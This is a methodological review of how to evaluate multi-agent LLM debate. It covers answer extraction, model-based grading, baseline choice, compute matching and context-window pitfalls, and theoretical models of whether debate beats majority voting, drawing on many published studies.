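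The rule for scoring ties can change the size of a debate's lead, because agents that have talked tend to agree, so they tie less often than independent ones. Suppose the vote ties on 6% of questions, always between the right answer and one wrong answer, and the debate never ties. The debate's lead is then three percentage points larger if ties count as errors than if they get partial credit. The program should also put answers into a standard form before counting them, so that "595" and "595.0" don't split the vote.

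### Grading free text with another model

A biography has no single correct wording, so testers often use another language model to grade it. A model can also grade short answers that a regular expression can't handle, by comparing them with a reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a large Nemotron model this way, and its judgments matched human judgments in 97.5% of 3,212 checks.

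A weak grader can be worse than a regular expression. On MMLU replies, Qwen3-14B's grades matched the Nemotron verdicts 98.6% of the time and the regular expression's matched 88.1%, but Qwen3-0.6B's matched only 50.2%. Munjal and colleagues also used Qwen3-0.6B to extract their completion models' answers. Extraction is easier than judging correctness, but the extracted answers would still need to be checked by hand.

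In the biography test of Du and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 both wrote and graded the biographies. For each fact on a reference list, it had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether the biography was consistent with the fact. A model that grades its own work may accept a false claim for the same reason it wrote it, or may favor its own phrasing. The reference facts limit the first problem. The bias toward its own phrasing might partly cancel out when debate is compared with a single agent, since the same model wrote both sets of biographies, but the test doesn't check this.

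The treatment of "uncertain" verdicts may matter more than the choice of grader. Du and colleagues ignored them, so leaving out wrong facts can raise a biography's score. A biography with six facts right and four wrong scores 60%. If it omits two of the wrong ones and the grader answers "uncertain" for both, it scores 6/8, or 75%, with the same six facts right. Du and colleagues observed that debating agents tend to omit facts they disagree about, so some of the rise from 66.0% to 73.8% may have come from omissions.

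Ferreira and colleagues used Google's Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS as judges, none of which took part in the debates. Each judge compared every claim in a biography with a reference article and marked it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Debate scored 55.6% and a single agent scored 54.6%. This gain was much smaller than the one Du and colleagues found, but the models and scoring method also differed.

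The judges often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.76 between the two OpenAI judges but only about 0.57 between either of them and Google's Gemma. Ferreira and colleagues therefore averaged the OpenAI judges into one vote, so that OpenAI wouldn't outweigh Google.

Grading with outside judges still has problems. Some of the debaters were Gemma-4 models, which come from the same company as the Gemma-3 judge. The score also ignored unverifiable claims, which made up more than 70% of all claims for every judge. One of the smallest models, LFM2.5-1.2B, had the highest single-agent score, partly because models in its family declined to write about unfamiliar people.

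Testers can check a judge for favouritism by comparing its scores with those of judges from other companies. If it rates its own company's models five points above the rest, and the outside judges score the same biographies equally, the gap probably reflects favouritism.

### Auditing the extraction

An audit has to cover every combination of model, prompt format and method, because a rule that works for single agents can fail on debate replies.

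1. Save every raw reply, so that a corrected rule can be applied without running the models again.
2. Draw 100 replies at random from each combination. Hide the reference answer and the program's reading, and have a person write down the final answer in each reply.
3. Compare the person's reading with the program's, and count missed answers separately from wrongly extracted ones.
4. Read a further sample of the replies in which the program found nothing, and note whether each was cut off, oddly formatted or really had no answer.
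5. Correct the rule, apply it to all the saved replies and check a fresh sample.
6. Report the extraction failure rate for each combination next to its accuracy, along with the number of ties.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checked 100 replies per model in this way and found that extraction succeeded at least 98% of the time for each. Even if a sample of 100 replies contains no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) is a good example of the fourth step. After improving its extraction for Korean, it examined ten remaining failures from each model, 160 in all, and found no valid final answer in any of them.

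## Choosing the baseline and matching the compute

Whether debate appears to help can depend on which simpler method it is compared with. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran Du and colleagues' debate procedure on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and got 74.7% on MMLU. One direct answer from the same model scored 65.3%, so debate seems to add about nine points. But one answer with a chain of thought scored 80.7%, six points above debate, and a majority vote among several such answers scored 82.1%, about seven points above it.

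### Five baselines, from weakest to strongest

A debate of three agents over three rounds takes nine calls to the model. These are the usual baselines for it:

| Baseline | Calls | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | Something in the procedure helps, perhaps only the written reasoning |
| One chain of thought | 1 | The extra calls help in some way |
| One agent that checks its own answer twice | 3 | The gain takes more than a second look |
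| Majority vote over the agents' first answers | 3 | The later rounds add something, for six more calls |
| Self-consistency at a matched budget | 9 | Exchanging answers is a better use of the computation than drawing more of them |

Self-correction can be a very easy baseline to beat, because checking sometimes makes answers worse. In the original experiments, ChatGPT's MMLU score fell by six points when it rechecked its work. Every paper on debate could also report a vote over the agents' first answers, which requires no extra model calls because the debate log already contains those answers. But a debate that beats this vote has also used three times as many calls.

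The most important baseline for testing whether discussion helps is self-consistency with the same compute as the debate. It is also useful to have the same number of agents revise their answers alone and then vote, which Du and colleagues also tried.

The order in the table is typical, but it doesn't always hold. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested Ministral 3 8B, a small chat-tuned model, on 150 GSM8K problems. A single greedy answer scored 90.7%, a debate 79.3% and a three-answer vote 74.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the vote's temperature of 0.7 was too high for this model, because some sampled solutions contained nonsensical arithmetic or no readable answer. Without the greedy score, debate would have looked like a gain of almost five points, and the vote's poor performance would have been easy to miss.

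The baseline also needs the same tools as the debating agents. AgentVerse, one of the debate methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, scored 85.6% on a programming test, compared with 78.1% for chain-of-thought prompting. But AgentVerse runs the programs its agents write and shows the agents the results. A single agent that could run its own code might have gained just as much.

### Four ways to count computation

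A matched budget can mean an equal number of calls, generated tokens or total tokens, or equal elapsed time. Total tokens are those the model reads plus those it writes. Elapsed time is how long a user waits for the answer.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debates of three agents over three rounds with votes among nine independent answers, and measured the compute for both methods in each unit. The table gives debate's compute as a multiple of the vote's.

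| Task | Calls | Generated tokens | All tokens | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.00 | 0.84 | 3.36 | 1.32 |
| MMLU | 1.00 | 0.93 | 3.51 | 1.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3.80 | 1.82 |

On GSM8K, debate generated fewer tokens than the vote but used more than three times as many total tokens. Almost all of the difference comes from agents having each other's replies as input. If the vote had used as many total tokens as debate, it could have drawn about 30 answers instead of nine.

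The choice of unit can also change which method looks more efficient in published results. In experiments by Du and colleagues, a two-round debate among ten agents beat a vote over 50 answers. The debate used only 20 calls, compared with 50 for the vote. But if all replies are equally long, it used more tokens. The agents wrote 20 replies and read 100, because each agent's second-round input included all ten first-round replies. That makes 120 replies' worth of tokens, compared with 50 for the vote.

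Elapsed time depends on the hardware. Nine independent answers can be generated at once, but the second round of a debate can't begin until the first has finished. With plenty of machines and replies that take ten seconds each, the vote takes about ten seconds and a three-round debate about thirty. The ratios in the table are lower than three to one because they come from a workstation with two graphics cards, whose capacity was split among a hundred questions at a time.

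Methods with the same token limit don't necessarily use the same number of tokens. Hu and colleagues allowed each method at most 960 generated tokens per question, split across three answers for the vote and seven messages by two agents and a moderator for the debate. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the vote typically used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, while the debate used between 422 and 518. Debate scored best in only one of four combinations of model and test, Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, where it scored 43.7% against 40.3% for the vote but used several times as many tokens.

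A shared token limit can hurt debate too. On GSM8K, the same Llama model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. Each debating agent's 320 tokens were split into 192 for its first solution and 128 for its rebuttal, while each answer in the vote could use all 320. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore report how many tokens each method used and how many replies reached the limit.

### An early negative result

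Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, were among the first to test debate against strong alternatives. They used GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. Three were medical, and the others covered everyday reading comprehension, arithmetic puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, graduate-level science and chess.

The three debate systems tested included the procedure of Du and colleagues and Multi-Persona, in which one agent proposes an answer, a "devil" agent argues against it, and a judge decides. The alternatives to debate included self-consistency and Medprompt, which varies how the question is presented and then combines several chains of thought.

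On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt's best score was 65%. The procedure of Du and colleagues reached 64%, self-consistency and a single agent each reached 60%, and Multi-Persona reached 58%. A debate system had the top score on only two of the seven sets, with a tie with self-consistency on only 50 arithmetic puzzles and a one-point lead at chess.

Smit and colleagues suspected that debate was harder to tune rather than inherently worse, and tested this by telling agents to agree with each other a given percentage of the time. When they set this to 90%, Multi-Persona went from the worst system on MedQA to the best. On the arithmetic puzzles, however, accuracy was higher when Multi-Persona's devil agent disagreed more. The setting that worked for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model.

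This is good evidence that debate is sensitive to its settings, but weaker evidence that tuned debate beats the alternatives. Smit and colleagues chose the 90% figure using 376 MedQA questions and then reported the result on all of MedQA, so they tuned and tested on some of the same questions. The tuned setup also involves little arguing, since the devil agrees nine times out of ten.

Another of their experiments is a fairer test of tuning. For each set of questions, they chose every system's settings using the other sets of the same type. On the medical sets, every system except Multi-Persona beat the single agent, but on the other sets, only Multi-Persona and self-consistency did. Settings that worked elsewhere may therefore not work on a new kind of question, and a comparison is fair only if the baselines get as much tuning as the debate.

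### Five debate methods against a chain of thought

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test of five debate methods on nine sets of questions, using four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 in its 8B and 70B versions. They adjusted the number of rounds so that each method made about six calls per question, and ran everything three times.

No debate method significantly outperformed a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test, and Multi-Persona did so in none. Adding agents or rounds seldom changed the outcome. Self-consistency, by contrast, kept improving with more tokens and usually scored highest.

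Earlier papers had reported that these methods work, and Zhang and colleagues found the same when they used the earlier papers' baseline. On GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 comparisons, by their count. A direct answer leaves a lot of room for improvement on some tests, as these scores for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Test | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Debate (Du and colleagues) |
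|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3% | 80.7% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| GSM8K | 91.1% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% |
| MATH | 71.7% | 72.9% | 74.0% | 75.4% |

On MMLU, asking the model to think step by step raised the score by 15 points over direct answers. Debate alone raised it by nine, probably because agents give some reasons when they respond to each other. A paper that compared debate only with direct answers would show a real nine-point gain, but readers couldn't tell that adding one sentence to the prompt improved the score more.

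The comparison with chain of thought isn't entirely fair to debate, though. Zhang and colleagues kept each method's original prompts, and two of the five methods, including Du and colleagues', don't explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning. On MMLU, this meant comparing a single agent that was asked to reason first with groups of agents that weren't. Both methods scored higher when Zhang and colleagues added the request.

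The results for mathematics fit this explanation. Asking for reasoning added only one to three points on GSM8K and MATH, most likely because the model writes out its working on such problems anyway. Du and colleagues' debate procedure beat chain of thought on both tests, and also beat self-consistency on MATH. According to the paper's text, this procedure did worse than chain of thought on all nine tests with GPT-4o-mini, but the paper's table shows debate ahead on these two and level on MMLU-Pro.

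The study shows that debate methods as published are a poor substitute for a good prompt. It gives weaker evidence on whether discussion helps agents that already reason well. Testing that requires giving debate and the baseline the same prompt and the same amount of compute.

### Twenty-three models against nine samples

Ferreira and colleagues ran that test in 2026. They used 23 open-weight models from eleven families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, and gave every method the same 100 questions from each test. In the main experiment, three copies of a model debated for three rounds with prompts that follow those of Du and colleagues. The control was a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model, with the same spread of temperatures. These are the averages over all 23 models:

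| Test | Single agent | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat the single agent by three to seven points on every test except arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%. It had no such advantage over nine samples. The two methods scored within a point of each other on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and sampling scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. Averaged over the tasks, debate used 3.4 times as many total tokens and took 1.6 times as long.

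Much of the gain over a single agent comes from a few weak models. With debate, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 46% to 78% on GSM8K, which accounts for over 40% of the total gain across all 23 models. As a single agent it scored 17% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies must have been unreadable or otherwise broken. The single agent's prompt also asks it to double-check its answer, which may have lowered some scores. Voting over nine samples raised the same model to 85% on GSM8K and 45% on MMLU, so voting fixed most of the problems that debate fixed.

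The significance test for CommonsenseQA treats the 23 models as the sample, which gives some reason to expect the same result from other models of this kind. But all 23 answered the same 100 questions, and a different 100 could change the gap. Ferreira and colleagues report that the pattern of significant results did change somewhat when they drew a second set of questions. The overall tie therefore seems more reliable than the loss on any one benchmark.

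They also varied the number of rounds, using ten teams that each combined three different models. Average accuracy over the four tests was 84.6% after one round, which is just a vote over first answers. It rose to 87.2% after two rounds and then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% through the fifth. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy peaked after two rounds and fell by more than two points by the fifth. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the first exchange, which also doubled the number of calls.

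Matching is harder for biographies, which have no majority answer. Ferreira and colleagues pooled the claims from nine independent biographies. They found that 64.6% of the pooled claims were accurate, compared with 55.6% for debate. But the pool contains many more claims than the three biographies from a debate, and it isn't a text you could give to a reader. Ferreira and colleagues attribute part of the independent samples' advantage to this pooling.

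### When a length limit decides the result

Before Ferreira and colleagues corrected their runs, debate seemed 1.8 points worse than sampling on average across 276 comparisons (23 models, four tests, and teams of three, five and seven agents). The cause was the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its prompt and reply.

A debate prompt grows every round, and reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. Five of the models ran with context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Once the transcript filled the window, the agent had no room to reply and returned an empty answer, which the program marked wrong. In some seven-agent debates with Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the replies in the final round were empty.

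Ferreira and colleagues re-ran every affected debate with a window of 131,000 tokens, and the deficit shrank from 1.84 points to 0.06. Individual scores could change much more. With the larger window, Qwen3.5-27B's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose from 24% to 82%.

A tester can work out the necessary window in advance. If every agent keeps the full history, its last prompt contains n × (r − 1) replies, and it needs room for one more:

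window needed = (n × (r − 1) + 1) × longest reply, plus the question and instructions

A debate with three agents and three rounds needs a context window that can hold seven full-length replies. At 4,000 tokens each, the replies take up 28,000 tokens, so a 16,000-token window is too small.

Another limit favoured debate on GPQA Diamond, where debate first appeared to lead nine samples by 3.2 points. The software was supposed to allow reasoning models 40,960 tokens of thinking, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which got only 4,096. Many of their samples broke off mid-reasoning, and for one model only 60% of the questions ended with a readable result. A debating agent that ran out of tokens could try again in the next round and build on what the others had found.

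When every method had the full allowance, the single agent scored 49.1%, debate 54.3% and nine samples 54.9%. Debate typically generated 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples, because agents that had read each other's answers finished sooner. That is a saving if compute is measured in generated tokens, but the third-round prompts were over 100,000 tokens long.

### Agents that revise alone

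A vote among independent answers doesn't let any agent reconsider. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used a control that does. Ten copies of a model answered each question and revised their answers twice, which takes 30 calls, and then voted. They did this under three conditions:

- In the debate condition, each agent saw its own previous answer and shortened solutions from the other nine.
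- In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer.
- In the noise condition, it saw solutions to unrelated problems in place of the other agents' solutions.

The noise condition tests whether the content of the other agents' messages matters. If debate helped only because a longer prompt led agents to change their first answers, irrelevant solutions should help about as much.

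The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with much larger ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects. Compute is measured in total tokens per question.

| Test and model | Single answer | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Debate cost | Self-correction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
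| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six rows. The noise condition, in which agents read solutions to unrelated problems, beat debate in five. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that these solutions were still coherent reasoning, so an agent might have picked up a useful calculation step or a clearer format from them.

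Most of the rows use 100 questions, each run three times. The significance tests seem to count these as 300 separate questions, which makes the results look more certain than they are. At a higher temperature, Qwen's order on MMLU reversed, and debate scored 61.7% to self-correction's 60.0%. The first row is the most reliable because it uses 1,017 questions. In that row, debate trailed self-correction by about two points and noise by about four.

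Token limits also affected this study. With at most 350 tokens per reply, 82% of the replies from Ministral's debating agents on MMLU had no readable answer by the third round, and debate trailed self-correction by 26 points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to three points.

How much more compute debate uses than self-correction depends on the unit of measurement. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the agents wrote almost the same amount under debate (2,428 tokens) as under self-correction (2,336), but read 15,812 tokens instead of 3,060. Debate used the same number of calls, 4% more generated tokens and 3.4 times as many total tokens. Commercial services usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. If written tokens were five times the price of read tokens, debate would cost 1.9 times as much as self-correction.

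A single-agent baseline, given a larger token allowance and told to work carefully and verify its answer, matched or beat debate in four of the six rows with between a thirteenth and a twenty-eighth of the tokens. With Qwen on MMLU, it scored 66.7% using 619 tokens. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, it did much worse than debate, scoring 43.5% against 58.8%.

That last case shows that repeated attempts can raise accuracy a lot. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard questions, so no vote among them could have scored higher. After two private revisions, the group scored 61.0%. The first prompt asked for no more than four lines of working, which may have made the first answers unusually poor. Bertalanič and Fortuna didn't include a vote among 30 independent answers, so their results show that revising alone beats revising together, but not that it beats self-consistency.

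### Reasoning models and larger models

The clearest exception to this run of negative results involves a model that can reason at length. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, developed a new form of debate and used the ordinary kind as one of their baselines, with three agents and three rounds. They gave self-consistency a matched number of samples. These are averages over four tests:

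| Model | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Ordinary debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 70.6% | 77.1% |

With Qwen3-8B, debate's lead over self-consistency comes mainly from two tests with long calculations. Debate scored 82.1% to self-consistency's 67.1% on the hardest problems in MATH-500, and 63.4% to 53.5% on engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. On economics, debate scored slightly lower. A 15-point gap on more than a hundred problems is too large to attribute to chance, and Jin and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour ordinary debate over self-consistency.

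It resembles the misleading lead on GPQA Diamond, where samples had run out of tokens and debating agents got another chance to finish. The chain-of-thought score of 62.7% on those MATH-500 problems is also low for a model of this kind. Counting how many of the independent samples ended without an answer would show whether the same thing happened here. Until then, this result is not yet strong evidence, though it is the best published reason to think debate might beat sampling on some reasoning models.

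The same question applies to some of the results from Ferreira and colleagues. On GSM8K, their three Qwen3.5 models scored between 97% and 98% with debate, but only 90% to 94% with nine samples. For each model, voting over the samples also scored two to three points below a single agent, although voting seldom hurts a model that is right so often. A token limit that cut some samples short would explain both results. They list a run with the full thinking allowance only for GPQA Diamond, where debate and sampling tied. If the limit did affect the other tests, correcting it would raise the sampling scores, so their main conclusion would stand.

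Most of this evidence comes from small models. Ferreira and colleagues chose them because debate has little to fix in a model that already answers nearly every question correctly. In their GSM8K results, debate removed about 27% of the single agent's errors. For a model that scores 97%, the same proportional reduction would raise accuracy by about 0.8 points. If the two methods disagreed on 2% of questions, detecting a 0.8-point gain at two standard errors would take about 1,250 questions.

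Harder questions would leave room for scores to improve again, so this is a limitation of the older tests more than of the strongest models. The number of calls is a more lasting obstacle. With nine calls per question for each of two methods, 1,250 questions require 22,500 calls, and a proper study repeats that for several models and settings.

The reliance on small models limits what we can conclude about debate in general. Discussion can help only if agents recognise better arguments, and a model with a few billion parameters may be too weak to do that reliably. The few results for larger models don't suggest a sharp change. In a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% with self-correction. Llama-4-Scout, the largest model that Ferreira and colleagues used, had debate and sampling scores within one point of each other on all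 four tests. Neither model is close to the strongest models of late 2026, which still need to be tested with matched compute on questions they often get wrong.

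## Whether discussion adds anything to a vote

A debate can beat a single agent even if its agents learn nothing from each other, because the procedure ends in a vote. A tester can separate the two effects by comparing a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote on their last:

gain over a single agent = (first vote − single agent) + (last vote − first vote)

The first difference is the gain from voting. The second is the gain from everything the agents did afterwards.

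Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared voting with debate using five copies of a model on seven tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 62.0% for a single agent, 72.4% for the vote and 69.9% for the best form of debate. Voting therefore raised accuracy by about ten points, and adding discussion lowered it by two and a half. For Qwen2.5-7B the averages were 72.1%, 76.9% and 73.8%, so voting raised accuracy by about five points and discussion lowered it by about three.

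The debates also take more model calls. Choi and colleagues don't count the agents' initial answers as a round, so their two-round debate takes 15 calls, compared with five for the vote. They tried two, three and five rounds. They also varied whether each agent read all the others' answers, read only some of them, or relied on a central agent to collect the replies. The table shows the debate with the best average for each model. Both debates have two rounds, but the Qwen agents read all the others' answers and the Llama agents read only some.

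| Test | Qwen, single | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, single | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 73.2% | 89.0% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| MMLU, medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 51.6% | 46.8% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
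| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 44.4% | 49.7% | 52.7% |

For Llama, voting scores higher than debate on every test except HH-RLHF, where the task is to pick which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. On that test, both methods score close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The Qwen result is less convincing, because the vote's lead comes entirely from the two tests with numerical answers. On the other five, debate averages 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. On arithmetic, debate does worse than a single agent, and accuracy falls in the first exchange, from 81.4% for a single Qwen agent to an average of 54.0% across the five agents. Replies could be at most 512 tokens long and had to end with the answer, so agents that discussed the other solutions at length may have reached the limit before giving one. Counting the replies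 without a readable answer would test this.

How answers are graded can reverse the result. When Choi and colleagues tested Qwen on GSM8K using the answer extraction of Du and colleagues, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues switched to their own answer format and extraction, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

They also ran a smaller check with three GPT-4 agents on four tests. After one exchange, debate and the vote scored within a point of each other on every test. This is closer to the overall tie that Ferreira and colleagues found than to the vote's clear lead in the table.

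### Agents that only count answers

Choi and colleagues explain the missing gain with a simple mathematical model. An agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one therefore answers correctly with probability 3/5.

The agent then reads a peer's answer and adds one to the matching count. A right answer raises its belief in the truth to 4/6, and a wrong answer lowers it to 3/6. The peer is a copy with the same counts, so it is right with probability 0.6. The agent's expected new belief is

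0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

which is where it started. The same holds for any counts and any number of answers. If the counts add up to S and the belief in the right answer is p, the count for the right answer is pS. Reading m answers adds m to the total and, on average, pm to the right count:

expected new belief = (pS + pm) / (S + m) = p

Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. Whatever has happened so far, its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate can still end with every agent nearly certain of the right answer or of a wrong one, but the average across debates doesn't change.

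This theorem is about the average agent, but a debate's score comes from a vote. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. A vote on their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. All five agents then read the same five answers, including their own, and arrive at the same new belief. If only two of those answers are right, each agent's belief in the right answer drops from 0.6 to (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Averaged over all possible first rounds, a vote on the second answers is right 66.7% of the time.

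In this model, discussion makes the vote slightly less accurate, even though the average agent is as accurate as before. All the agents are influenced by the same sample of answers, which may by chance contain too many wrong ones. The effect reverses on questions that agents usually get wrong. With counts of 2 and 3, the vote's accuracy rises from 31.7% to 33.3%, because an unrepresentative sample can now tip the vote toward the right answer.

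### The assumptions behind the result

The derivation assumes that an agent's peers have, on average, the same belief as the agent. That is reasonable for copies of one model that all read each other, but it fails for an individual agent in a mixed team. If the peer in the example were right with probability 0.8, the expected new belief would be 0.8 × 4/6 + 0.2 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63. A weak agent gains from reading strong peers, but the strong peers lose from reading its answers. Choi and colleagues show that the team's pooled belief still stays the same on average if all agents read each other and have the same total count.

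The more doubtful assumption is that agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them. Suppose an agent sees through half of the wrong solutions it reads, and so gives a wrong answer only half a count on average. Treating every wrong answer as worth exactly half a count, its expected belief becomes

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/5.5 ≈ 0.62

A gain of two points per answer read would add up quickly over several rounds. If wrong solutions were more persuasive, belief in the correct answer would drift down instead. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's own critique of the arguments to the counting model and similarly finds that belief rises on average if the critique favours the truth.

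Choi and colleagues tested the martingale directly on formal logic questions by running the next round of a debate five times and averaging the results. In six such tests, the agents' accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, close to the predicted zero. They also describe average accuracy as essentially flat over five exchanges. That fits most of the tests, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% after the first exchange to 40.5% after the fifth. The series starts after the first exchange, so it leaves out the 27-point fall on arithmetic.

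### A theorem in which debate wins

Hu, Tan and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote on the first answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) presents this theorem alongside the one from Choi and colleagues.

The theorem treats each reply as evidence about a hidden concept, such as the correct way to set up a word problem. It assumes that an agent's next reply depends only on the concept it has inferred. It also assumes a "correct seed", meaning that at least one first reply fits the true concept better than any other concept. Two conclusions follow:

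- If a round contains a reply that strongly fits the true concept, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than it would be without such a reply.
- Under some further regularity conditions, the debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers.

The first conclusion is weaker than it looks because it also holds for the counting agents. An agent with counts of 3 and 2 moves from 3/5 to 4/6 after a right answer and to 3/6 after a wrong one, so a right answer helps, but the agent doesn't improve on average. Only the second conclusion contradicts the idea that the whole gain comes from voting.

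Some made-up numbers show how a single good reply could win. Suppose an agent considers a right and a wrong set-up equally likely, and then reads five replies. Four use the wrong set-up, and each is twice as probable if that set-up is correct. The fifth works through the right set-up so clearly that it is 20 times as probable if that one is correct. The odds in favour of the truth become

20 / (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 1.25

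or a probability of about 56%. If the good reply carried no more weight than the others, the odds would be 2/16 and the probability 11%.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from the same kind of formula but reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that as the number of similar replies grows, those replies outweigh both the minority replies and the question itself. The chance that another round changes the concept the agents favour approaches zero as more copies of one model are added. Expected final accuracy also falls as more agents share a misconception. The first two results concern very large groups, so they don't show how strong the effect is among three or five agents.

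Estornell and Liu also measured the pull directly by showing a model 11 replies and varying how many gave a randomly chosen answer. The more replies gave that answer, the more often the model repeated it. In their accuracy tests, debate among six GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 88%, but the only baseline is a single model, so the results don't show whether debate beats a vote.

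Yoa and colleagues regard the two theorems as compatible. In their view, debate neither helps nor hurts when agents are alike and exchange everything, and it helps when at least one agent starts with the right answer. But these conditions overlap, since copies of a model that exchange everything will often include one with the right answer. Whether debate helps depends on whether right answers come with stronger evidence than wrong ones, and whether agents can recognize which evidence is stronger.

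### What would separate the theories

When equal numbers of peers support a right and a wrong answer, an agent that only counts votes should be equally likely to switch to either, while one that weighs arguments should switch to the right answer more often. That difference should grow when the agent can read its peers' reasoning. To test this, a study has to record every agent's answer before and after the exchange and the number of peers on each side. It also needs a version of the debate in which agents share their answers without their reasoning.

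In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from its first answer: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support from their peers. When agents saw only their peers' answers, those that had been wrong switched to an available right answer 33% of the time, while those that had been right switched to a wrong one about 24% of the time. When they also saw their peers' reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%.

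These agents leaned towards the correct answer by eight or nine points, which is evidence against the strict counting model. Reading the arguments made them easier to persuade in both directions but did not increase the lean. Agents with wrong answers may also have been less sure of them to begin with, which would make them easier to persuade whatever they read. The results therefore give little support to the idea that better arguments win.

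A lone right answer doesn't have much influence either. Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peer answers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no right answers in the set, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the ordinary debates, some wrong agents stuck to their answer when they reconsidered it alone. About half of them had no peer with the right answer.

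The results may depend on the model. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate between copies of Qwen2.5-3B stayed close to the martingale and gained little over the vote, while copies of the newer Qwen3-4B improved across rounds under the same procedure. We would expect this pattern if newer models are better at checking a solution than at producing one, but two small models are too few to establish a trend.

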